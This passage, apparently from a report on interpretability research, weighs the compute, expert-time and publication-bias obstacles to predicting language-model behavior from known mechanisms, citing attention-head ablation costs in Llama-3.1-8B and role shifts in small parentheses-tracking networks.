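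The amount of computation required is one reason for doubt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so disabling them one at a time takes 1,024 tests. If one head can take over when another is disabled, researchers must also test the 523,776 pairs. Counterfactual simulation multiplies the computation needed to check an answer by the number of comparison prompts, so a five-token answer with ten comparison prompts takes about 50 passes through the model instead of five. The mathematics competition allows each entry an hour on eight GPUs per problem.

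Experts' time may be a greater obstacle, because an expert first has to propose a mechanism. Huang and colleagues used mechanisms proposed in earlier research, and their MMLU results show what happens when the proposed mechanism is incomplete.

Comparing many networks also becomes impractical for large models. The 270 parentheses networks had at most 153,000 parameters each, and training them and some recurrent networks took about 25 GPU-hours. Llama-3.1-8B has about 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them, so nobody is likely to train hundreds of versions of it to learn which attention patterns predict which behavior.

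The mechanism can also change between ordinary inputs and test inputs. Among the parentheses networks, only 77% of the heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings still did so on the test strings. A forecast that assumes each head keeps its role would be wrong about the other 23%, even if the researcher had correctly described what they do on ordinary strings.

Published studies do not reliably show how often a mechanism is known well enough to predict behavior. Researchers tend to choose tasks where they expect to find an understandable mechanism, and studies that find none are probably less likely to be published. A fair estimate would require choosing the tasks and models first, recording a forecast for each, and counting the failures. The mathematics competition follows part of this procedure by testing entries on hidden problems, but it tests only predictions of whether a model will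 keep succeeding, not of what it will output.
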